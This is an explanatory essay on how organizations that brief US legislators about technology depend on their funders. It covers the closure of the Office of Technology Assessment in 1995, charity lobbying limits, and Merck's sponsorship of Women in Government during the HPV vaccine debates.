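# The fragility of organizations that teach legislators about emerging technology

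## Who teaches legislators about technology, and who pays

Legislatures in the United States write laws on genetic testing, encryption, drones and artificial intelligence (AI), but few of their members have worked in those fields. Members get much of their information about new technologies from intermediary organizations, which are groups outside the legislature, such as nonprofits, associations of legislatures and university centers, that explain technical subjects to legislators or their staff. Most of these organizations depend on money that someone else can withdraw. An organization's fragility is how easily it loses its ability to brief legislators, or its independence, when one funder, sponsor or politician turns against it.

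### Legislative capacity

Legislative capacity is a legislature's own staff, time and expertise. The House of Representatives had 9,247 staff in 2023, only 4.7% more than in 1977, according to *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023). The count is approximate because it is based mainly on House telephone directories. An average member's office had 15 staff, and the eight or so in Washington covered every subject on which the member votes. Committee staff, who can specialize, fell from 1,891 to 1,170. The Committee on Energy and Commerce, which handles much technology law, had 88.

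The Senate had 6,019 staff in 2022, according to *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023). Of these, 1,194 worked for committees, including 71 for the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

State legislatures vary far more in staffing. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted more than 33,000 legislative staff in the states, the District of Columbia and the territories in its 2021 census. New York, California and Pennsylvania employed nearly a quarter of them. South Dakota has 105 legislators and fewer than 100 staff, even in session. Ballotpedia's *States with a full time legislature* gives an average of 1,250 staff where lawmaking is a full-time job and 160 where it takes about half of one. State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures* uses NCSL's test of capacity, which includes having the information to make independent,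 informed decisions. By that test, a part-time legislature with a handful of researchers has far less capacity than the governor's agencies and the companies it regulates.

Congress also has two research agencies. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, writes nonpartisan analysis for members and committees and trains their staff. Its fiscal year 2026 appropriation was $136.1 million (CRS, *Legislative Branch*, 2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, also produces technology assessments, which describe a technology and set out policy options. GAO (2025) traces these assessments to the Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory agency that Congress closed in 1995. GAO's science and technology team had 116 staff in 2021 (GAO, 2022). GAO reports that the team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in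 2024.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives Congress substantial but limited help in understanding technology. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), by GAO's acting head, lists 44 technology assessments that the agency had finished or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles, on subjects such as drug development, cybersecurity and the training data of generative AI. No title concerns weapons made with AI's help or loss of human control over AI. Requests and mandates from Congress take up at least 95% of GAO's resources, so the agency mostly studies what Congress has already thought to ask about.

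GAO also depends on Congress for its money. Brown told senators that GAO would shrink from 3,353 staff to 3,210 even if it received the 5.9% increase it wanted for fiscal year 2027. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee instead approved a bill that would cut the agency's appropriation by 24.6%, from $811.9 million to $611.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. An amendment to give GAO more money failed, 27 to 33.

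In *State of the Congress 2024*, Goldschmidt (2024) reported that 81% of senior congressional staff felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. One Senate legislative director wrote that overloaded staff "seek out compromised assistance from private sector entities with conflicted interests". However, the share very satisfied with access to nonpartisan expertise inside the legislative branch rose by 20 percentage points in a year. Only 138 of some 2,700 invited staff answered, so these figures are indicative at best. In an earlier round, summarized in the Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis*, just 6% were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to consider policy.

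### The outside teachers

The Congressional Management Foundation, which ran those surveys, is itself an intermediary organization, a charity that trains congressional offices. The funders of its 2024 survey included the Hewlett Foundation and the software company Salesforce.

Associations of legislatures, of which NCSL is the largest, serve whole legislatures. They bring legislators together without, in principle, taking a position. They also do research on request. NCSL's staff answered 2,661 research requests in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*, from sponsors and journalists as well as legislators and their aides. Other associations enroll individual legislators and may let companies take part alongside them. Some of these circulate model bills that legislators in many states can introduce as their own.

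Think tanks and advocacy groups publish analysis, testify at hearings and brief offices in private. University centers offer courses and reports backed by the university's reputation. A few advisers, such as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, have congressional charters but depend heavily on federal agencies for their income. Fellowship programs reach furthest into the legislature by placing a technically trained person in a legislator's or committee's office for a year or so. An outside donor pays the fellow's salary, though to a visitor the fellow looks like any other member of staff.

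### What each payer can threaten

| Source of money | Who tends to rely on it | What the payer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures' dues | Associations of legislatures | Stop paying, leave, and encourage other states to leave |
| Government grants and contracts | Chartered advisers, universities, associations | Cancel, delay or refuse to renew; attach conditions; cut many recipients at once |
| Corporate sponsors | Associations of legislators, conferences, policy nonprofits | Withhold renewal; press for a place on the agenda; leave when the association becomes an embarrassment |
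| Foundations | Think tanks, university centers, fellowships | Change strategy when a grant ends; confine the money to chosen projects |
| A single large donor | New nonprofits and fellowships | End the organization by leaving; expose it to attacks aimed at the donor |

Dues look like the safest source of funding because no one state contributes much of the total. But departures can spread, especially when one party comes to see the association as belonging to the other. Government grants often come from the executive branch, which can cut off funding for an adviser that legislators want to keep. Corporate sponsors seldom tell an organization what to say. A sponsor that sells the technology under discussion can get much of what it wants by meeting legislators at the event, and the organizer can allow this without changing its briefing papers.

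How an organization may spend its money matters as much as who provides it. It can spend core funding on anything, while a project grant covers one piece of work. A nonprofit with ten project grants may look secure but have nobody free to answer a legislator's unexpected question, because no grant pays for that time. If one grant ends, the nonprofit also cannot use the other nine to keep that team employed.

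### Lobbying as a legislative subsidy

Advocacy groups have their own reasons to give legislators free help. Political scientists had long noticed that lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. That is odd if lobbying consists of buying votes or changing minds, since both should lead lobbyists to undecided legislators. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, offers another explanation. In its model, a legislator cares about several issues but lacks the time and staff to pursue them all. The lobbyist supplies policy information, political intelligence and labor, a "legislative subsidy" that works like a matching grant.

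In a hypothetical example, a legislator's office has 40 hours a week for technology policy, which it divides between data privacy and AI safety. An outside group offers an hour of expert work for every hour the office spends on AI safety. The office can now get 40 hours of work on privacy, 80 on AI safety, or some mixture. A member who cares about both issues will probably do more on AI safety, even though the group hasn't changed the member's opinion. A member who doesn't care about AI safety will spend no time on it and so get no help from the group.

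The theory's main prediction is therefore that outside groups will help their allies, especially those willing to work, and leave opponents alone. The theory also implies that when a group disappears, its allies keep their views but lose the means to act on them. It further implies that an issue no well-funded group cares about will get less legislative effort than its importance justifies, even if every legislator is honest and every briefing is accurate.

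The theory fits an advocacy group better than it fits a convener such as NCSL, which has members from both parties in every state and cannot choose whom to serve. It also takes legislators' goals as given. When a technology is so new that many legislators have no settled view of it, the older idea of lobbying as persuasion may explain more, and the first competent briefing a legislator receives could matter a good deal.

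### The line between education and lobbying

Many of these organizations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. They pay no income tax on their charitable work, and their donors can deduct gifts. In return, they may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only within limits, though they may educate legislators without limit.

The legal definition of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. For charities that choose the spending test described below, a message to a legislator or aide is direct lobbying when it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. An email urging a senator to support a named AI bill meets this definition, but a workshop on how companies train AI models counts as education. Grassroots lobbying is an appeal to the public that refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it and encourages people to act, for instance by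 calling their representative.

Treasury regulations make an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Such work may conclude that a bill should pass if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The charity must not distribute it only to people on one side, and the text must not directly urge readers to contact legislators. Another exception covers technical advice that a committee or other governmental body, rather than an individual member, requests in writing, as long as the answer is available to all of that body's members.

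By default a charity must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase with no fixed number behind it. Under section 501(h) most public charities can choose a spending formula instead. For a charity that spends $3 million a year on its exempt purposes, the limit works out as follows:

| Slice of spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
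| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
| Total: $3,000,000 | | $300,000 |

No more than a quarter of that $300,000, or $75,000, may go to grassroots appeals. The overall limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. A charity that goes over pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that normally exceeds 150% of its limit over four years can lose its tax exemption.

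A charity with a $3 million budget can spend at least $2.7 million on briefings, courses and reports without approaching the limit on lobbying. The rules constrain donors more. Private foundations face a heavy tax on money they earmark for lobbying, so many avoid anything that resembles it. A cautious foundation may prefer to fund a report on AI in general rather than a memo on the bill a committee will vote on next week, though the committee's staff may need the memo.

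### Four outcomes and a measure of exposure

Pressure on an intermediary organization can have four outcomes. In closure, the organization or its briefing unit shuts down. In withdrawal, the organization survives but stops briefing legislators, perhaps because the subject has become too politically risky. In capture, its advice comes to serve those who pay for it or depend on it, whether or not anyone intends this. With a loss of credibility, the organization continues its briefings, but legislators, or one party among them, no longer trust what it tells them.

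An advisory group's closure is easy to date. Capture by a funder is the hardest outcome to establish, because an adviser may agree with its funder for good reasons, and the evidence has to come from what the adviser left out or changed after receiving the money. An adviser can lose credibility without doing anything wrong, since a plausible accusation can be enough. Trying to avoid one outcome can also cause another. A group may run out of money if it turns down sponsors to protect its reputation, but if it accepts them to stay open, it may lose the trust that made its briefings useful.

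For the financial part of the risk a simple measure helps:

months of cover = 12 × reserves / yearly income lost

Suppose the $3 million charity holds $750,000 in reserves and gets half its income from one foundation. If the foundation leaves, the charity has 12 × 750,000 / 1,500,000 = 6 months of cover. If ten funders paid equal shares and one left, it would have 30 months. The Texas legislature, for example, holds its regular session every other year, so a group with six months of cover could fail between sessions. The formula should include only reserves that the charity may spend freely. It assumes that costs stay the same, no new money arrives and no other funder leaves, though in practice others may follow the first. It does not measure capture, but an organization with two years of cover is better placed to refuse a funder's request than one with two months.

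### Frontier AI risk

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, strains these arrangements most. Frontier AI risk is the chance of severe harm from such models. The harm could come from misuse, as when an attacker uses a model to break into the computers that run a power grid, or an untrained person uses one to make a biological weapon. It could also come from loss of human control, if AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. This definition excludes many AI subjects that legislatures deal with more often, such as biased hiring software and faked images in election campaigns. Legislators can learn much about those subjects from constituents' complaints. For frontier AI risk, they depend on specialists to explain what current models can do, and many of those specialists work for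 the companies that build the models or on grants from a few donors.

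## Congress closes its technology office, 1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Congress's own agency for explaining technology, started work in 1974 and closed in September 1995, after a new Republican majority stopped funding it. OTA had no donors or sponsors who could withdraw, and it answered to a board of legislators from both parties. Outside intermediary organizations lack these protections, yet Congress closed OTA within a single budget cycle.

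### How OTA worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to learn early about the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. Members wanted their own source of advice because most of their expert witnesses in the 1960s came from the executive branch. As Kunkle (1995) recounts in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, the original bill let the president choose four members of the office's board. Representative Jack Brooks objected that this would give the president control, and the House voted for a board made up entirely of legislators.

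The final law, passed in 1972, gave OTA a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, with the director as a nonvoting member. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove the director early. Committee chairs could request studies for themselves, for the senior minority member, or for a majority of the committee. The board could also order a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Other legislators had no right to request one. The law also required executive agencies to give OTA information on request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a power that no nonprofit has.

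For each study, OTA put together a team from several disciplines, hired specialist contractors and convened a panel of experts and interested parties who often disagreed. Amo Houghton, a Republican member of OTA's board, wrote in his farewell, *In Memoriam* (1995), that as many as 1,500 outsiders took part in some years. A full study took 18 months to two years. OTA could not recommend a policy, so its reports set out several options and the likely consequences of each.

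OTA published about 750 documents, including full assessments, background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. By the 1990s it was publishing around 50 a year. Its staff also testified at hearings and informally advised committee aides. In *Fact Sheet* (2019), Graves and Schuman consider this informal help at least as important as the reports.

Congress gave OTA $21.97 million for fiscal year 1995, then took back $0.7 million during the year. The law capped OTA's "staff employees" at 143 from 1985 to 1995, but *On the Edge* (1995), an American Institute of Physics bulletin, put the number of employees at 190. The higher figure probably includes contractors. OTA reported exactly 143 staff every year from 1985 to 1991, then 193 in 1992, when the Congressional Research Service thinks OTA may have begun counting contract workers.

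### A question about generic drugs

OTA's first study began with Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired both its board and a Senate health subcommittee. Drug manufacturers and administration officials had given the subcommittee contradictory testimony on whether cheaper generic drugs could match brand-name ones. OTA had planned to consult its advisory council of outside experts before choosing topics, but the council would not meet for another month. Kunkle reports that Senator Ernest Hollings called the delay "ridiculous". The board approved the study without consulting the council.

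In July 1974, a panel led by Robert Berliner, the dean of Yale's medical school, concluded that existing standards did not ensure that two versions of a drug were bioequivalent, meaning that they deliver the same amount of active ingredient to the body at the same rate. It urged the government to create an official list of interchangeable products. The Food and Drug Administration issued bioequivalence rules in 1977 and published a list in 1980. The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984 then let manufacturers win approval for a generic drug by showing bioequivalence, and required the agency to keep publishing the list.

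The report was one of several causes, since state governments had also asked for such a list. This slow influence seems to have been typical. Coates wrote in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* that OTA's effects were more often subtle and indirect than clear and identifiable.

Graves and Schuman, whose organizations wanted Congress to revive OTA, credit it with saving $368 million on computers at the Social Security Administration and at least $60 billion through its warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that financed substitutes for oil. Congress abolished the corporation, but falling oil prices had already weakened the case for keeping it.

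### Trouble with the board

In OTA's early years, its own overseers nearly captured it. *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that board members had their own aides working inside the office. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, a *New York Times* columnist had accused Kennedy of taking over the agency, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. Appropriators also cut the office's budget.

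The second director, Russell Peterson, tried to make OTA more independent by drawing up his own list of subjects to study. Congress did not welcome this, and he left after about a year. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, ran OTA from 1979 to 1993. He surveyed committees each year about what they needed and kept out of partisan fights, while the board became less involved in hiring and choosing expert panels. These changes won OTA trust in both parties, but they also tied its work closely to what committee chairs wanted. Kunkle argues that this made it easier in 1995 to say that another congressional agency could do the same job.

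### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, including Congress. In March 1995 Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the legislative branch, said he intended to end OTA's funding. In June his House counterpart, Ron Packard of California, brought a spending bill to the floor with no money for OTA.

Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to restore the office's funding. Houghton proposed reducing the amount to $15 million and moving the work into the Congressional Research Service. The House accepted Houghton's version by 228 to 201, but then rejected the amended proposal by 214 to 213. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democratic members who were trying to vote. The next day the leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the House approved the $15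 million by 220 to 204, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995).

The Senate Appropriations Committee refused this compromise. It wanted OTA closed and argued that a merger would substantially harm the Congressional Research Service. On July 20, Hollings and five other senators, two of them Republicans, offered an amendment to give OTA $15 million. The Senate set it aside 54 to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995).

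A committee of members from both chambers settled the differences between the two bills on July 27, siding with the Senate. COSSA, an association of social science organizations, reported in *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) that the committee agreed with Senator Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that OTA was "a luxury". Each chamber could only accept or reject the final text as a whole, so OTA's supporters could no longer amend it.

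OTA closed on September 29. President Clinton vetoed the spending bill days later, objecting that Congress had funded itself before finishing the rest of the budget, but in November he signed a near-identical bill that included $3.6 million for an orderly closure, about two months of OTA's normal spending. The staff hurried to finish what they could, and Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported that they expected to issue 60 to 65 reports that year. They had to abandon several large studies, including one on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and small states.

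### The case for closure and the replies

Packard mainly argued that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. He praised OTA's professionals but told the House that the Congressional Research Service and GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, "can do the same thing as OTA". Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors rather than scientists, that the research service was busy answering members' requests, and that both faced cuts of their own. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until November 2002, which supports Inouye's argument.

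The complaint that OTA was slow had more merit, and some of the agency's supporters shared it. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, said reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. OTA's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted that this sometimes happened, but said his staff gave interim reports or testified on unfinished studies when committees asked.

Charges of bias centered on missile defense. In 1984 OTA published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, doubted President Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against nuclear missiles. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the plan and of disclosing sensitive information. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him to keep it. Heritage replied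 that the three were unsympathetic to missile defense. As late as 1988, Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted."

Carter's doubts look sound in hindsight, as the United States never built the shield. Accurate studies can still favor one party if that party chooses the subjects. Democrats held the House for all of OTA's working life before 1995, so they chaired every House committee that could send it a request. Heritage's own 1984 paper called OTA's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies, but it also asked Congress to review OTA's procedures.

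The last argument concerned Congress's budget more than OTA's work. Republican leaders wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's $2.4 billion budget before cutting other programs, and closing OTA would supply about 11% of that cut. A Heritage spokesman acknowledged that OTA did useful work but said closing it would make eliminating other functions "far easier". Fazio answered that the House bill was already $26 million below its spending limit. Houghton, who also wanted a smaller government, said his colleagues were not choosing their cuts carefully.

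Graves and Schuman judge this symbolic purpose to have been by far the main reason for the closure, but it doesn't explain why Congress picked OTA. *Congressional Quarterly* called the office an "easy kill" because it had no large constituency to protect it. Gibbons made a similar point to Leary: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The rules on requests kept OTA from being swamped, but they also meant that most members never dealt with it directly. The 1994 election replaced the committee chairs, and with them many of the members who had.

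In its 2026 article, the Federation of American Scientists says that OTA closed for lack of demand, which seems too strong. OTA served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year, by Houghton's account, and the House voted to save a reduced version of it. But too few of the members who had just gained power used it.

### A private successor

Some people who wanted to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) said that universities, the National Academy of Sciences or private contractors could do its work. Former OTA staff tried to continue that work through a small nonprofit, the Institute for Technology Assessment, but it never became a regular adviser to Congress or approached OTA's size.

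OTA's advantages had come largely from its place inside Congress. Committees asked it for studies, agencies had to answer its questions and the annual appropriation paid its staff between projects. A nonprofit would have had to win a grant or contract for each study, and readers would have wondered who had paid for it. In a 2006 essay that the Congressional Research Service quotes, Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that members "must be suspicious" that anyone writing an external report has an undisclosed agenda.

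The Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University keep OTA's publications online, so congressional staff can still read them. But committees can no longer ask OTA to study new questions.

### The House's study groups

The new majority also closed other sources of briefings besides OTA. In January 1995, on its first day in power, it changed House rules to abolish 28 legislative service organizations. Members pooled money from their office allowances to pay for these groups' shared staff, and the House gave some of the groups office space. Republicans argued that the groups spent public money with too little accounting. Many Democrats saw the change as an attack on groups that served them, such as the Democratic Study Group and the Congressional Black Caucus.

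Two of the 28 did work similar to OTA's. The Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, founded in 1976, briefed members on long-term trends in technology and society. The Environmental and Energy Study Conference, founded in 1975, explained pending environmental and energy bills to members of both parties. The rule change took away the shared staff who organized the briefings and wrote the summaries, though members could still meet on these subjects.

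The study conference's work survived best, because its leaders had set up a separate nonprofit, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, in 1984. The institute had its own money and still holds briefings for Congress. The Clearinghouse also had a companion nonprofit, the Congressional Institute for the Future, but it did not become a lasting replacement. Former staff of the women's caucus founded a new nonprofit, Women's Policy, Inc., in 1995. The publisher Congressional Quarterly took over the Democratic Study Group's analyses of bills and sold them by subscription.

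Groups that already had an independent budget, or a publication that people would pay for, were much better placed to survive than those that relied on the House. But the survivors now depended on donors and customers to fund advice that legislators had once paid for together.

### What took OTA's place

Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The Congressional Research Service kept its science analysts, and in 1999 it spread many of them among its other divisions. Its managers believed this gave Congress more complete analysis, but Peter Blair, a former OTA assistant director, thought it badly diluted coverage of science policy.

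GAO came closest to replacing OTA. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. GAO studied the use of fingerprints and other biometric measurements at the border, with advice from 35 outside experts. It had published only 16 assessments by April 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. OTA typically issued about 50 publications a year, although many were shorter than a full assessment.

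In 2019 GAO created a larger team for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. GAO has a reputation for careful auditing and, as a much larger agency, more political protection than OTA had. Critics say it is better at judging existing programs than at looking ahead, and that its reports offer fewer policy options.

Congress has also not given GAO's technology team its own law, as it did for OTA. Committees set the team's tasks mainly through the reports that accompany annual spending bills, so its position can change every year. When House appropriators backed a 49% cut to GAO in 2025, officials said the technology work might end, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025). Congress did not enact that cut.

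### Attempts at revival

Congress ended OTA's funding but never repealed the 1972 law. In principle it could reopen the office by appropriating money, appointing a board and hiring a director. Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, tried for about ten years to get it to do so, or to build something similar:

- In 2004 the House rejected his amendment to create a technology assessment center within GAO, by 252 votes to 115.
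- For fiscal year 2011 he asked for $2.5 million to restart OTA, expecting its budget to grow to about $35 million, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* describes. Congress did not provide it.
- The House later refused another $2.5 million by 248 votes to 164. io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science* counted 217 Republicans against the money and 155 Democrats in favor.

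Supporters of reviving OTA came closest in 2019, when the House voted $6 million for it and a bipartisan House committee on modernizing Congress unanimously recommended its return. But a study Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead, and creating a science adviser's office. The panel did not evaluate a revived OTA, because Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO's capacity. The final budget gave OTA nothing and GAO an extra $40 million, but did not create the adviser's office, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020).

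Artificial intelligence has since become the main example for OTA's supporters. A letter released by the Office of Rep. Mark Takano (2023) warned that gaps in members' technical knowledge made it easy for companies to act as their advisers. In 2025 Takano, a California Democrat, and 33 colleagues asked for $6 million to restore OTA. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) reported that lobbyists for AI companies were circulating draft bills in Congress. The federation offers legislators technical help, but said its small policy team could not handle the speed and scale of AI.

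The latest bill, H.R. 10946, appeared in late October 2026 and would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Its sponsors are Takano, three other Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which responds to the old complaint about slowness. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry could work there for up to a year (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). They would bring current knowledge, though some would be advising on industries they expected to return to.

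The bill specifies no funding, and supporters introduced it with about two months left in the session. Even if it passed, the office would need money from the same appropriations committees every year.

### Denmark and Britain

Houghton listed Denmark and Great Britain among the countries that had copied or adapted OTA's approach. Their offices went in opposite directions.

Denmark set up its Board of Technology in the mid-1980s. It became known for consensus conferences, at which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and writes its conclusions for parliament and the public. The government withdrew the board's state funding in its budget for 2012, and the board became an independent foundation that year. It has since relied largely on project grants, many from European research programs. The board kept its expertise, but it now divides its attention between the Danish parliament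 and other clients.

Members of the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, an association of legislators and scientific bodies, launched Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in 1989 with money from charitable foundations and other donors. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001, after legislators of all parties had used it for more than a decade. Its best-known product is a briefing note of about four pages, which any member can read before a debate.

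## Corporate sponsors of legislators' groups: Women in Government and ALEC

Britain's Parliament took over the cost of its technology office from charities and other donors within four years. State legislators in the United States who wanted an organization of their own have often turned to companies for money instead, and critics have accused two of these groups of being captured by their sponsors. Women in Government, a small bipartisan nonprofit, took money from the drug company Merck while its members introduced bills to require Merck's new vaccine. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which is much larger, gives companies a vote on the model bills that its legislators take back to their states.

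### Women in Government's cancer campaign

Women in Government holds conferences and briefings for female state legislators. In 2003 it set up a task force on cervical cancer, which is almost always caused by human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus. In August 2004 the group opened a resource center that gave legislators current information and a place to share ideas and draft bills.

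In its first report on the subject, Women In Government (2005) scored the states out of 16 points on their screening rates, public insurance coverage and laws on the disease. Massachusetts came first with 12 points, and Tennessee and Texas came last with 4 each. The group said its members had already introduced bills or resolutions in 18 states and passed them in 13.

The campaign addressed a real problem, but some of its advice also helped companies that funded the group. According to *Cervical Cancer Screening Initiatives Sought By Women In Government*, an article in the trade publication The Gray Sheet, the report urged states to mandate coverage of an HPV test made by Digene. *HPV legislation in Maryland*, a page on SourceWatch, a wiki critical of corporate lobbying, lists Digene, Merck, and Merck's rival GlaxoSmithKline as funders. It is unclear when each company began funding the group.

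### The vaccine bills

The Food and Drug Administration approved Merck's vaccine, Gardasil, in June 2006. In trials it gave complete protection against the two strains of HPV that cause about 70% of cervical cancers. It cannot cure an existing infection, so a federal advisory panel recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12, before most become sexually active. The three doses cost $360, and Merck had no competitor yet. If states required the vaccine for school attendance, as they do for measles, Merck could expect billions of dollars in sales.

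The Washington Times (2007) reported that Merck and Women in Government urged legislators to prepare the bills while federal approval of the vaccine was still pending. Maryland state senator Delores Kelley said she had heard of the issue through the group. Her bill, introduced on January 18, 2007, required the vaccine for girls entering sixth grade but let parents refuse on moral or religious grounds.

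That same month two Maine legislators, Marilyn Canavan and Andrea Boland, attended the group's conference at a Florida resort. In CorpWatch's *Merck's Murky Dealings*, Canavan said the vaccine presentations "seemed one-sided to me". Boland said that when she raised questions, someone asked whether she wanted her daughter to die of cancer. She also said that people planning the next year's program had to find out what the sponsors wanted. CorpWatch campaigns against corporate abuses, and its account of the conference relies on these two women. But Canavan was one of the group's state directors and a former head of Maine's ethics commission.

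Other members backed the vaccine out of conviction. Connecticut Representative DebraLee Hovey told Women's eNews (*HPV Vaccine Mandates Face Public Hesitation*, 2007) that she had "lobbied their mother intensely" to have her two stepdaughters vaccinated.

Merck also lobbied legislators directly, and CorpWatch reported that the company wrote the Florida bill. On February 2, Texas Governor Rick Perry bypassed the legislature and ordered the vaccine for girls entering sixth grade. Perry's former chief of staff was by then a Merck lobbyist, and the mother-in-law of Perry's current chief of staff was a state director of Women in Government.

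### How the funding came out

At the end of January 2007, the *Baltimore Sun* and then the Associated Press reported that Merck was funding Women in Government. The Associated Press story, which the *Lawrence Journal-World* ran as *Drug maker funds lobbying efforts on cervical cancer vaccine*, also reported that a senior official from Merck's vaccine division sat on the group's business council. A Merck spokeswoman replied that the company had disclosed its support. Neither Merck nor the group would say how much money Merck had given.

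The group's president, Susan Crosby, said that Merck's grants were "unrestricted" and that the group decided the content of its own educational work, according to *Merck Encouraging States To Mandate HPV Vaccine For Middle-School Girls* (2007), a summary of the *Sun*'s report. A group can spend core funding like this as it likes, but it still depends on the sponsor to renew the grant.

Merck suspended its lobbying for school requirements on February 20. Its medical director for vaccines, Richard Haupt, called the company's role "a distraction" from its goal of reaching as many women and girls as possible, according to the Associated Press' *Merck suspends lobbying for mandate for its vaccine against cervical cancer* (2007). Parents' groups, religious conservatives and doctors had all objected. Haupt said the national associations of pediatricians and family physicians, which supported wide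 use of the vaccine, had questioned the timing. They wanted public money for uninsured girls first, and more time to inform families. The vaccine historian Arthur Allen said in O'Reilly's *Merck ends push for HPV vaccine mandate* (2007) that Merck had to retreat because it had lost the support of both the public and health officials.

The disclosure also hurt legislators who had backed the bills. The local blog Advance Indiana (2007) reported that, during an Indiana Senate debate, a Republican suggested that Merck had bought off colleagues who belonged to the group. Canavan resigned from Women in Government on March 2.

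Legislators eventually introduced bills to require the HPV vaccine in 41 states (Colgrove 2010, *School Mandates for HPV Vaccination*). By the end of September 2007, only Virginia had passed one, and Arizona and Texas had banned requiring the vaccine (Guttmacher Institute 2007, *States Take Action*). Merck's campaign contributions don't explain that result. The company gave Virginia politicians $135,750 between 2000 and 2006, less than it gave those in New Jersey, Florida, California, Pennsylvania or Texas (Institute on Money in State Politics 2007). Today Virginia, Rhode Island, Hawaii and the District of Columbia require the vaccine for school, according to *A comprehensive review of HPV vaccination policies in the United States*.

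### Capture when the advice is sound

In 2012, public health researchers published peer-reviewed case studies of Merck's role in these debates in six states. They interviewed 73 people involved in HPV vaccine policy and analyzed press reports and archives. They found that Merck had supplied information, lobbied, drafted legislation, and mobilized female legislators and doctors' organizations. Legislators relied heavily on the company for scientific information. Most interviewees thought it acceptable in principle for a vaccine maker to lobby, but felt that Merck had been too aggressive and secretive. All six states were actively debating the vaccine, so the study cannot show how much Merck mattered in states that ignored the subject.

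The medical claims have held up well. St. Jude Children's Research Hospital says today's HPV vaccine, which covers more strains than the original, is safe and can help prevent more than 90% of the cancers that HPV causes. Women in Government was not captured if capture means only that a sponsor makes an adviser tell legislators something false.

But legislators had to decide whether to require the vaccine that year, as well as whether it worked. It had been on sale for about seven months, and CorpWatch noted that Merck had tested it on just 1,184 children aged 9 to 15, whom researchers had followed for 18 months. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended a "go-slow approach", and the Pew Research Center reported that several vaccine experts feared a rush to mandates. Merck had reason to hurry because GlaxoSmithKline was developing a competing vaccine. A briefing could describe the trials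 accurately and still omit the case for waiting a year or two, and Canavan and Boland's account suggests that the conference did so.

The group's defenders can point out that it took up cervical cancer in 2003, when the vaccine was still in trials. Kelley said that public health had motivated her, and Hovey plainly believed in the vaccine. Merck may simply have supplied a legislative subsidy, free help that let legislators do more of what they already wanted. The evidence that sponsors influenced the program is fairly strong, but the evidence that the money changed the group's advice is incomplete, because nobody disclosed when the payments began or how large they were. The secrecy also did harm, because opponents could use it to discredit a good vaccine.

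Women in Government still holds conferences for legislators. A recent, undated agenda includes a drug company executive's talk at the opening session, as well as a lunch open to legislators and the group's business council. Merck has become more open about at least some of its giving. Its *2Q2026 Transparency Report* (2026) lists educational grants by recipient, amount and date.

### How ALEC works

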